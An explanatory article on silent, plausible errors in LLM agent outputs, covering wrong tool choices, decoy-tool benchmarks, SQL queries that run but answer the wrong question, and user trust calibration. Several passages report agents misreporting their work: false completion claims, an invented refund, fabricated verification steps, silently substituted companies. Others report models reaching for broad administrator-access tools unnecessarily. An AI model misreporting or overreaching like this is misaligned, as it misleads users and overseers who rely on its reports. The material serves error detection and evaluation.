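# Detecting Silent Plausible Errors in LLM Agent Outputs and Calibrating User Trust

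## What silent plausible errors are

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. An LLM agent is such a model working in steps, in which it calls outside software, reads the results and decides what to do next. People use agents to search databases, analyse data, write code and handle customer requests. When a step fails, the software often returns an error message that makes the failure obvious. Errors are harder to detect when there is no such message. For example, an agent may search the wrong table, or a database may drop half of a query, and the agent still gives a fluent but wrong answer.

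A *silent error* is an error that produces no error message, so the run looks successful. A *plausible error* is a wrong output whose form and content give a reader no obvious reason to doubt it. An error can have one property without the other. For example, if an agent reports minus three samples and no error message appears, the error is silent but not plausible. Plausibility depends on the reader, since a curator who knows a collection well may spot a wrong total that a newcomer would accept.

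Silent errors seem to be common, though the count depends on the definition. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, classed about 75% of failures as silent and about 25% as explicit, in tests that included OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini. Its silent class is broad, and the largest part of it was missing or underspecified output. Wrong facts and wrong entities, which come closest to plausible errors, accounted for about 28% of failures.

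### The agent loop

The model only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". Ordinary program code around the model, called the *harness*, carries out its requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

In an invented example, a catalogue lists 2,000 tissue samples. Of these, 1,200 are human, 260 come from liver (human, mouse or rat), and 140 are both human and from liver. A researcher asks an agent how many samples are human and from liver. A run without mistakes returns 140.

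1. The harness sends the model the question, together with a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
2. The model outputs a *tool call*, a request to search the samples with organism set to "human" and tissue set to "liver".
3. The harness sends that request to the catalogue, which returns the number 140.
4. The harness adds the number to the text so far and sends the whole text back to the model.
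5. The model outputs either another tool call, and the cycle repeats, or a final message: "The catalogue holds 140 human liver samples."

The step-by-step record of the calls, the results and the text is the *trace*. Most users read only the final message.

Much of what goes wrong happens because the model receives a tool's description and its result, but not the code that produces the result. If the catalogue computes its number in an unexpected way, the model has only the number to work from.

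### Where the run can go wrong without a message

An agent can get a plausible but wrong answer by choosing the wrong tool. Suppose it needs to count samples, and the catalogue offers one tool that searches samples and another that searches donors. The agent calls the donor tool and gets 95, which is too low because some people gave more than one sample. The call was valid and the tool worked correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) classifies this as wrong tool selection. It distinguishes this from wrong tool usage, where the agent picks a suitable tool but fills in inputs that the tool does not define or values that nothing in the task supports.

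Even with the right tool, the agent can still word the query wrongly, joining the two conditions with "or" instead of "and". The catalogue then counts every sample that is human or from liver and returns 1,320. That count is correct for the query, but the researcher asked for samples that are both human and from liver.

A tool can return a wrong answer without any sign of an error. Suppose an agent counting one species' liver samples in a catalogue filters by "organism", but the filter is named "species". A strict service would reject the unknown name, but a lenient one ignores it, counts the liver samples from every animal, and returns 260 with a status code that means success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) calls this a silent API failure, where an API is the interface through which one program requests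 data from another. Several well-known public data services behave this way.

An error can also occur in the analysis. Suppose the catalogue returns records in pages of 100, with a line stating that 140 match in total. The agent counts the records on the first page and uses 100 as the total, even though its input included the correct figure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has categories for tool output that agents misread and for relevant results that they don't use.

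The agent may correctly get 140 but claim in its final report that it confirmed the figure against a second database, when the trace contains no such call. This false assurance might persuade a careful reader to skip a check.

So the researcher might receive 95, 1,320, 260 or 100 in place of 140, each in the same tidy sentence.

### Crashes, inventions and lies

A crash stops the run or leaves a message, and an agent that refuses a task or hands it to a person signals that the work is not done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) contrasts these with what he calls false success. In one example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund when the database has no record of one, and the customer leaves satisfied but never receives the money.

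An error can be silent to the user even when the system produces an error message, because the message may never reach them. The model may treat the message as ordinary text and write a confident answer around it. Wu (2026) coined the term "fail-plausible" for this pattern in *When Errors Become Narratives*.

Silent plausible errors also overlap with *hallucinations*, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The standard example is a chat answer with no source. When researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation, it made up three different titles, all wrong.

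The 260 liver samples have a different origin. The catalogue did return that number and the agent copied it correctly, so someone who compared the answer with the trace would find it supported. Whether it is a hallucination depends on what counts as the truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word from translations unrelated to their source text, through any fluent falsehood, to the actions of agents. It then proposes that an output is a hallucination when it makes a claim that is false according to a stated reference. By that definition, 260 is a hallucination if the reference is the catalogue itself, but not if it is the tool's reply. A check for invented facts usually takes the retrieved material as its reference, so it would miss this error. Agents also invent things, and an invented lookup result that nobody notices is both a hallucination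 and a silent plausible error.

Deliberate deception needs more than a false statement. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The same sentence could arise in three ways. The model might lack the information and produce something that sounds likely. It might echo the user's apparent belief because its training rewarded agreement. Or it might have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. Shi and colleagues use "deception" broadly enough to cover all three cases, but they reserve "strategic deception" for cases with evidence that the model has an objective, represents misleading the person as advancing it, and chooses its output on that basis.

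A wrong count provides none of this evidence. The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) likewise exclude miscalculations, misread options and unsupported inferences unless something else points to an attempt to mislead, and a contradiction alone is not enough. To argue that the agent that reported 260 was trying to mislead, an investigator would have to show, for instance, that its answer changes when the task's incentives change.

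### Why a fluent report is weak evidence

A report is evidence that the work went well only to the extent that bad work would have produced a different report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this exact:

odds of right after reading = odds of right before × (share of right runs with such a report ÷ share of wrong runs with such a report)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is right in 80% of runs and writes a fluent, confident report in 99% of its right runs and 97% of its wrong ones. Reading such a report should raise a user's confidence that the agent is right from 80% to only 80.3%. If 99% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones pass a test, a pass should raise that confidence from 80% to 97.5%.

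There is reason to expect the two shares to be close for fluency. OpenAI explains that spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so large models rarely get them wrong, while arbitrary facts such as a pet's birthday follow no pattern a model could learn. Training therefore makes a model's text fluent well before it makes the content reliable. The same model also writes the report whether or not the catalogue dropped a filter three steps earlier, so the report should be about equally fluent either way.

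Most available measurements come from programming. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing reports with their action logs in 5,851 real sessions, 83% with Anthropic's Claude Code. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. Later edits are a rough proxy for mistakes, since people also change code that works, but the gap is too small to help a reader detect mistakes.

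Reports themselves can also be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The paper also points out that the quality of a report can vary separately from the quality of the work, since an agent can describe unfinished work accurately or good work badly.

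*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which the presentation, wording and length of an explanation affected users' confidence regardless of the quality of the answer. Language models that grade other models' work have a similar weakness. Advani tested five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they gave higher completion scores to runs containing confident claims of completion, regardless of what had actually happened.

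### How an early error spreads

The agent loop has no step that removes a wrong result. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the harness builds each new input by appending the latest tool result to all of the earlier text. If a result is wrong, everything the model produces afterwards depends on an input that contains the mistake.

Suppose the researcher also wants a budget and schedule for sequencing the samples, at $50 each and ten a day. Starting from 260 samples, the agent calculates $13,000 and 26 days, but the true figures are $7,000 and 14 days. The agent's arithmetic is correct, so someone who checks it will be reassured. Long runs can make the mistake harder to find. When the text grows past a limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and such a summary can keep "260 human liver samples" but omit the query that would have exposed the mistake.

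In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for where the fault entered in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, taken from collections released in 2025. In most of the sample, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those. An LLM annotated the runs and no human checked even a subset, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Since every run had failed, the study also can't show how often agents catch an early mistake and recover.

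Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make an error. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and no later step repairs an earlier one, a run of 50 steps is right throughout only about 61% of the time (0.99^50). This is a rough guide, because real steps are not independent and agents do sometimes recover. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, also found that failures compound more than proportionally as tasks get longer.

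### Trust, reliance and calibration

The user has to decide whether to accept each answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI advice, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong output, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct output. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output.

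| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Calibration* is how closely confidence or trust matches how often the output is correct. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and a user is well calibrated if their trust in the agent matches its accuracy.

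Good calibration does not guarantee appropriate reliance. If 90 of 100 answers are right, and a user who knows that rate rejects ten at random, the user will on average accept 81 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and reject 9 right answers and 1 wrong one. That is 82 good decisions, fewer than the 90 from accepting everything. To do better than blind acceptance, the user has to tell *which* answers are wrong, which is difficult because plausible errors by definition have no obvious signs.

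Calibration also needs somebody who can establish what the right answer was. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers apply the idea to open-ended decisions where nobody can. The objection has little force for a count of liver samples, because the count can be checked against the catalogue. It has more force for choosing an analysis to suit a messy dataset, where competent experts might disagree. The nine cases that follow cover the causes of silent errors, then the checks that catch some of them, and finally the judgement of the people who have to use the results.

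## Tests of wrong tool selection with decoy tools

If an agent counts donors when asked about samples, it has made a mistake before it receives any data, and nothing in the trace looks like a failure. One way to measure how often agents make this kind of mistake is to add tools that no task requires and count how often agents use them. Anand and Chattaraj did this in August 2026 with what they call *canary tools*.

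### What an agent sees of a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2024) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP tool definition consists mainly of a name, a description and a list of expected inputs, and the model has to choose a tool using only this information.

Tool definitions are often poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited 10,831 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. About 73% had repeated tool names, often generic ones such as "get_data", and in 3,449 cases the text misstated what an input meant. Wording also affects which tool an agent picks. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4o-mini chose among five servers that did the same job, only one of which had an improved description. The model picked that server 72% of the time, against 20% by chance. Position matters too. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and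 colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on sets of equivalent tools and found that some fixed on one provider while others favoured tools listed early.

In the small open models tested in *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026), wrong tool picks mostly happened after the model had noticed the right tool, not because it had overlooked that tool in a long list. Chen examined 198 wrong picks and measured attention, the internal weights that set how strongly each part of the input influences the output. In 80% of the wrong picks, the correct tool had received more attention than any other candidate, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of the failures, and listing it twice fixed 17%.

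### Six types of decoy

Anand and Chattaraj built their decoys by altering the definitions of real tools. They made one decoy of each type from each real tool, for a total of 72 decoys.

| Decoy type | How it differs from the real tool | A wrong pick in the experiment | Weakness it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic decoy | Similar purpose and a new name, but the description mentions cached data | For the latest dollar–yen rate, GPT-4.1 called "find_online", not "web_search" | Matching on the name and missing the warning |
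| Parameter trap | Different input names, plus a required access key that the agent lacks | For the weather in Delhi, Llama 3.1 8B called "get_weather_v2" | Not checking whether it can supply the inputs |
| Capability mirage | The description boasts of extra power | For news of Nvidia's earnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called "advanced_news_search" | Preferring an impressive tool to a sufficient one |
| Prerequisite blindness | Reaches private resources, but the description omits the login | To read a local file of notes, GPT-4.1 called "private_read_file" | Overlooking the permissions a tool needs |
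| Temporal decoy | Carries an old date or version | For the latest climate-summit news, Llama 3.1 8B called "news_search_2023" | Ignoring the age of the data |
| Granularity trap | Takes no inputs and handles one fixed case | For a five-day forecast for Mumbai, Claude Opus 4.8 called "get_forecast_mumbai" | Not checking that the tool's scope fits the request |

In one test of capability mirages, GPT-4.1 had to convert a distance in miles and called "advanced_convert_units", a decoy version of the ordinary converter. Mirages of this kind advertised "research-grade accuracy" on the hardest cases. Converting miles to kilometres has no hard cases, because a mile is exactly 1.609344 kilometres by definition and the task is a single multiplication. The agent therefore gained nothing by choosing the decoy, and it risked an error if the decoy worked differently from the ordinary converter. For example,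 if the decoy treated the input as nautical miles, it would convert ten miles to 18.5 kilometres instead of 16.1, and few readers would notice.

Only some decoy types produce an error message when the agent wrongly selects them. A missing access key or a failed login stops the call, and the harness can pass on the error, which gives the agent a reason to try something else. Cached exchange rates, news from 2023 and a forecast with the wrong scope all arrive as normal results, so these errors are silent. They are also plausible, since an old exchange rate looks much like a new one. A capability mirage also produces no error message, but its answer may well be correct.

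### Results for eight models

The experiment tested a top-tier and a cheaper model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model attempted 120 tasks at three decoy densities, with three tool orderings at each density, for a total of 8,640 runs (8 × 120 × 3 × 3).

The main measure is the *susceptibility rate*, which is the share of tool calls in each task that go to decoys, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes four calls on one task, one of them to a decoy, and two calls on another, neither to a decoy, its rate is (0.25 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.125.

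In the main condition, where each task came with the decoy types most relevant to it, the rate ranged from 1.0% of calls for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

More expensive models did not consistently resist decoys better. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted them better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI's top-tier GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4.1, the most susceptible of the six commercial models. One reason seems to be that each model has different weaknesses. GPT-4.1's susceptibility rate for capability mirages alone was 0.579, whereas GPT-5.2 was unusual among the strong models because it was often susceptible to prerequisite blindness. The experiment tested only one model per tier from each company, so it can't separate the effect of tier from that of the company's training.

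Capability mirages were the decoys that worked best on strong models. Most of the other types rarely fooled any models except the small open ones. Anand and Chattaraj tested whether strong models avoided decoys only because they recognised stock phrases in the descriptions. They softened those phrases and ran another 2,880 tests. For example, a mirage that had promised research-grade accuracy became an "optimized variant with extended precision". If the top-tier models had been relying on the phrases, their average rate of choosing decoys should have risen, but it changed little, from 0.079 to 0.075. GPT-4.1's rate for mirages fell from 0.579 to 0.492, which suggests that the exaggerated claims had made it more likely to choose them.

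A similar preference for the grander tool appears when that tool works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three with broader access. All six tools could do the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 used a broad tool unnecessarily in under 10% of scenarios, but Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Temporary faults made models use broad tools more often. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two. In such cases the answer may be correct, but the user has no sign that the agent used administrator access to get it.

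Adding more decoys affected the models differently. When every task came with all six types, GPT-4.1's susceptibility rate for mirages dropped to 0.286, perhaps because it read the descriptions more carefully when the list was crowded. Qwen3-8B's overall rate rose from 0.291 to 0.715. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to improve, to 0.167, but it made so few calls that it completed only 4% of its tasks. A low susceptibility rate is therefore hard to interpret without the completion rate.

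Agents sometimes noticed the mistake and switched to a proper tool. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 82% of the runs where it had called a decoy and Llama 3.1 8B in 18%, though the Opus figure is based on at most 41 cases. Across all models, agents that recovered completed the task 52% of the time, compared with 16% for those that did not. This gap probably overstates how much recovering helps, because stronger models are better at both recovering and finishing tasks. Greater susceptibility to decoys went with lower task success (correlation −0.34), but decoys did not significantly lower the success of the most robust models.

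The tool results were synthetic, so when a task called for a real-world fact, the language model that graded the runs checked whether the agent had proceeded coherently, not whether the fact was true. A run that took its climate news from the 2023 tool and summarised it neatly could count as a success. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how often agents choose the wrong tool, but weak evidence of how often that choice leads to a false answer. The link between wrong choices and task failure may be due more to decoys that block a run than to decoys that mislead the agent without causing a visible error.

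### Tools that agents skip or ignore

An agent can also fail to call any tool, or call the right one and then disregard the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026), a test presented at ICML workshops, measures these failures separately. Of its 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, 750 require a tool. The other 250 are control tasks, such as explaining a concept, that the model should answer directly.

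In the tasks that require a tool, the tool returns a planted value that contradicts what the model probably learned in training. For example, a share-price tool might return $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. If the model calls a tool, the harness returns the planted value, and the model must then answer without further calls. An answer of $180 would show that the model had not used the result. A fixed set of rules and two language models each label every run, and the majority label is used.

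Grok 4.3 did best of the 19 models on the main leaderboard, calling the tool and using its result faithfully in 86.3% of the tasks that required one. The table gives percentages for six of the models. The last column covers the control tasks, and the others cover the tasks that required a tool.

| Model | Used the tool properly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented data | Called a tool needlessly |
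|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Models with nearly the same overall score can fail differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B both used tools properly about 79% of the time, but Claude ignored results more than twice as often as Qwen. Size does not explain the differences. Llama 3.1 70B is about as large as Qwen2.5-72B, but it called a tool on most of the control tasks, while Qwen called no tools on any of them.

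On the tasks that required a tool, skipping it was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Not all of these failures were silent, because the label includes refusals to answer. The instructions for both judging models also include calls to the wrong tool under this label, so these figures may include some wrong selections.

Some skipped calls are very hard to spot from the answer. Soni left two small models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, off the leaderboard because neither made a clean tool call on the tasks that required one. Several of their answers still cited a tool as the source and gave plausible values. Mistral's lack of clean calls may have been partly due to the software that extracts tool calls from the model's text.

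Models ignored tool results most often in finance, even though the finance instructions state that "the tool return is ground truth". Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity under the fixed rules alone, which are stricter than the majority vote. The rate is possibly higher in finance because models remember plausible share prices and market values and use them instead of the tool's figures. The test rewards complete trust in tools, so a model with a high score can still repeat a wrong reply from a correctly chosen tool.

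Other tests suggest that better selection alone would still leave many failures. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) ran 20 models with real MCP servers and classified 36.7% of about 6,900 failures as tool-related. The rest came from misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or misusing the evidence. *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* gave five agents only the correct tools on 427 of the MCP-Atlas tasks, which brought modest gains. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed different stages of tool use in seven models and found that disturbing the tools' output did the most damage.

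### Checks on tool choice

A simple program can catch many of the failures in ToolFailBench by searching the trace for the required call and comparing the figures in the answer with those the tool returned. Neither check would catch the agent that reported 95 donors as samples, because it made a call and copied the number correctly.

To catch that mistake, a reviewer needs to know which other tools the agent could have used. A useful log would record the chosen tool, its inputs, and the full list of available tools, in order and with their descriptions at the time. If the log shows that the agent answered a question about samples with "search_donors" while "search_samples" was available, the error is easy to see. Reviewers also need to check the inputs. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents* reports that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches, which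 skewed the results, until the company changed the tool's description.

Better tool descriptions can prevent some wrong picks. Anthropic recommends giving each tool a clear, distinct purpose and grouping related tools under a common prefix. For the catalogue, a good description might read: "Counts tissue samples. One donor may have given several. To count people, use search_donors." The results for capability mirages are also a reason to leave boasts out of descriptions. Chen's findings suggest that prompt changes can help only to a limited extent, at least in small models.

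Shorter lists also help, but they can leave out the right tool. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 93.1% of the time from lists whose length varied with the request, against 87.1% when it always saw five tools. On one set of 370 tools, lists averaging seven entries included the right tool 90.3% of the time, so the agent could not choose correctly for about one request in ten. Showing 50 tools raised the inclusion rate only to 90.8%.

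Developers can also use decoys to test an agent before deployment and whenever its model, tools or tool descriptions change. Checking for one expected tool can penalise an agent for finding another valid route, and decoys avoid this problem. For the catalogue, a developer could add "search_samples_2023" and "search_samples_mouse" to a test copy, ask for the current number of human liver samples, and count the calls to each. The order of the tools should vary between runs, since position affects the choice. Reporting each type of decoy separately also makes sense, because a model that never picks an outdated tool may still pick one whose description exaggerates what it can do.

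A test must include enough tasks for the absence of decoy calls to be informative. If an agent calls no decoy in 120 independent tasks, its true rate of decoy calls could still be about 2.5% of tasks, since an agent with that rate would complete all 120 without calling one about 5% of the time (0.975^120). If the test had only 20 tasks, the true rate could be about 14% by the same calculation.

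## Database queries that run but answer a different question

An agent that has chosen the right tool still has to give it exact instructions. For a database, it usually writes these in SQL, the standard language for querying data stored in tables. An SQL query specifies which tables to read, which rows to keep and what to calculate from them.

A database rejects a query that breaks its rules, for example by naming a column that does not exist. But it runs any valid query, even one that does not fit the user's question. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) calls a rejected query a syntax error and a query that runs but returns the wrong data a semantic error. In its example, a user asks for the top product and the model writes a query that returns a single row. If two products tie for first, the user sees only one.

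Strong models now make few syntax errors. On 113 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark meant to resemble real business databases, 96.2% of GPT-5.5's queries passed the syntax check but only 62.0% were correct, so about nine in ten of its failures were silent. When Chen and colleagues gave the model hints drawn from earlier mistakes, every query ran and 79.4% were correct, so all of the remaining failures were silent. The hints came from the same 113 questions, and correctness improved less on new ones.

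### How a join can count an order three times

Suppose a shop has two orders. Order A is worth 100 and contains one item, and order B is worth 200 and contains three. Total sales are 300. An agent writes this query to calculate them:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.id
```

A join combines the rows of two tables that share a value, here the order number. The database creates one row for each matching pair, so order B appears three times:

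| Order | Order amount | Item |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Lamp |
| B | 200 | Chair |
| B | 200 | Desk |
| B | 200 | Rug |

The amounts now add up to 700. The query is valid and links the correct columns, but it repeats each order's amount for every item in the order. This repetition affects other figures from the joined table differently. The average order comes out as 175 instead of 150 and the number of orders as four instead of two, but the largest order is still correct at 200.

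Double counting can also reverse a comparison. If January had one order of 300 with a single item and February had one order of 200 with three items, the query would give 300 for January and 600 for February.

The simplest fix is to add up the orders table without joining it to anything. Adding up only the distinct amounts gives 300 here, but it would return 200 instead of 400 if both orders were worth 200.

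### The most common mistakes

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) classified wrong queries in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, a study of systems that decline to answer when repeated queries disagree. Four models specialised in SQL answered 508 benchmark questions, each of which came with a reference query. The researchers ran each model's query and the reference query on the benchmark's own database and on dozens of versions with different data, and rejected an answer if the two results differed on any version.

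An AI reviewer, OpenAI's Codex running gpt-5.6-sol, then examined 742 distinct rejected answers in two separate passes, and a further pass settled the disagreements. It judged that the model had made a real mistake in 288 of them and attributed most of the others to vague questions or faulty reference queries. The table shows how the reviewer classified the 288 mistakes, with invented examples.

| Mistake | Queries | Share | Example |
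|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | 129 | 45% | Includes cancelled orders in sales |
| Wrong join | 44 | 15% | Matches customer numbers to order numbers |
| Wrong aggregate | 31 | 11% | Counts orders when the question asks for their value |
| Wrong grouping | 30 | 10% | Totals sales by name, merging two customers called Ana Silva |
| Wrong set operation | 26 | 9% | Lists customers who bought a lamp or a desk, not both |
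| Wrong order or limit | 19 | 7% | Returns the five smallest orders, not the five largest |
| Wrong projection (columns returned) | 9 | 3% | Returns customers' numbers when the question asks for names |

No human checked these labels. The breakdown also leaves out wrong answers that the test accepted. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two of the models, they found 15% and 18% of the accepted answers wrong.

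Some mistakes have no effect until the data change. Of the 30 queries with wrong grouping, 24 gave the right result on the benchmark's own database, compared with 24 of the 129 with wrong filters and 3 of the 44 with wrong joins. Many of the queries with wrong grouping grouped rows by a name instead of a unique number. That works until two customers share a name, so a query that gave the right result when someone checked it could later give a wrong one.

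### Self-correction in an astronomy database

A common safeguard is to show the model any error message and let it try again. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira et al., 2026) tested this on the database of ALeRCE, a Chilean-led service that classifies objects from sky surveys. The database has 25 tables and 304 columns. In the paper's step-by-step method, the model selects the relevant tables and columns, rates the question's difficulty, plans the harder queries and then writes the SQL. If the query returns an error or runs for more than two minutes, the model gets one chance to fix it.

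With Claude Opus 4.6, self-correction removed every execution error except timeouts and one undefined column. It did not fix semantic errors, because a query that runs without an error never triggers self-correction.

The researchers tested 13 models on 52 questions, with ten runs of each. For seven of the models, the table shows the percentage of runs that returned exactly the right rows using the step-by-step method and self-correction.

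| Model | Simple (32 questions) | Medium (10) | Hard (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 44 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 27 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 50 | 37 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88 | 32 | 36 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 87 | 44 | 28 |

Without self-correction, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94, 38 and 53, so the second attempt added only three to six points. The remaining failures include timeouts as well as silent errors. With only ten medium and ten hard questions, one question can move a score by ten points, so Opus's higher score on the hard ones may mean little.

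A repair could also turn a visible failure into a silent one. After a timeout, the instructions tell the model to make sure the query places at least three conditions on one large table, and to add more if necessary. An extra condition might make the query fast enough by excluding objects the astronomer wanted.

One of the paper's own examples shows how hard a wrong filter can be to spot. Astronomers often write dates as a running count of days, the Modified Julian Date. The example asks for objects first classified as supernovae between 17 and 21 August 2024, and it gives 60173 as the start date. But that is 17 August 2023, and the correct number is 60539. This may be just a misprint, but a query with that number would run normally and return objects from the wrong year.

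### Guessed names, guessed values and substitute companies

Traces show how agents arrive at such queries. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces from the KAMI benchmark of three open models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1). Some tasks asked for figures from a company database, and Roig read 30 runs of each task per model. The agents had a tool that returned the database's schema (the list of its tables and columns).

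Granite usually guessed table and column names instead of looking them up. For example, it queried a table called "orders" when the real name was "enterprise_orders", and the database returned an error. In 13 of the 30 runs on the simplest database task, it eventually read the schema and answered correctly. In some of the others, it found the right table but kept guessing the column names. Sometimes it then dropped the condition on region, so the query ran without an error but totalled the orders from every region.

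Guessed values are harder to catch, because a query still runs when it filters for a value that no row contains. Granite filtered for the region "SW" without checking how the database recorded regions, got 0 and did not investigate. Llama failed a six-question task in 17 of 30 runs, mainly because it guessed values. Some of the questions did have 0 as the right answer, so a result of 0 does not prove that the query was wrong.

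Granite and Llama also confused columns. When asked for orders above an amount such as 24,734, they sometimes compared that number with the order's ID instead of its value. Roig suspects this happens because training examples rarely include amounts of money that aren't round numbers. DeepSeek, the strongest of the three, failed 10 of 30 runs on a task with irrelevant tables because it multiplied the order amount by an unneeded product price.

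Some questions concerned a company that was not in the database. DeepSeek and Llama sometimes found that the company was missing and then used one with a similar name. In other runs, DeepSeek removed the company condition and included every company. The substitution often appeared in the trace, but the task was to write the answers to a file, where a reader would see only a number.

Simple instructions prevented many of these failures. With an instruction to start with the schema, Granite's successes rose from 13 to 30 out of 30. On the task with six questions, DeepSeek's average success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5% with instructions to read the schema and to answer 0 if a company was missing. The instruction to answer 0 gave away the benchmark's correct answer. For a real user, "this company is not in the database" would be better than 0, which suggests that the company exists but ordered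 nothing.

### Automatic warning signs

Users normally don't have the reference answers that a benchmark provides. Chen and colleagues write that detecting semantic errors requires either a known answer or a person's verification. Certainty probably does require one of these, but software can find some suspicious queries without either.

*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that checks queries for 14 warning signs. Nine come from the database, for instance from running parts of the query separately, and five come from asking a language model about the query. In one example, a user wants to know how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The query returns 0, but the right answer is 26. The query contains three mistakes: it writes "jesenik" without a capital, it looks for "Female" where the database stores "F", and it matches client numbers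 to account numbers. The 0 is a useful warning because it looks suspicious. If the agent fixed only the first two mistakes, the query would return 23, which is still wrong but doesn't look suspicious.

Gong and colleagues tested the warning signs on queries from several systems, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now a much older model. The table gives results for CHESS, the most accurate of these systems. *Precision* is the share of flagged queries that were wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong queries that the sign flagged. The last column follows from how each sign works.

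| Warning sign | Precision | Recall | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is empty, or a column is all zeros or blanks | 98% | 13% | Any wrong answer that looks normal |
| A single condition matches no rows | 81% | 11% | A filter for the wrong value when that value exists |
| The join links columns that the schema does not connect | 100% (2 queries) | 0.4% | Double counting through a valid join |
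| The query joins more tables than it needs | 55% | 9% | Double counting when the question needs both tables |
| A value also appears in another column that fits better | 39% | 6% | A wrong calculation on the right column |
| The language model judges the query wrong | 50% | 16% | A misreading that the model repeats when it checks |

The sign for unnecessary tables should catch the query that returned 700, since that query uses no information from the items table. It would not help if the user had asked for the value of orders that include furniture, because the query would then need the items table to find the furniture. An order with a chair and a desk would still count twice.

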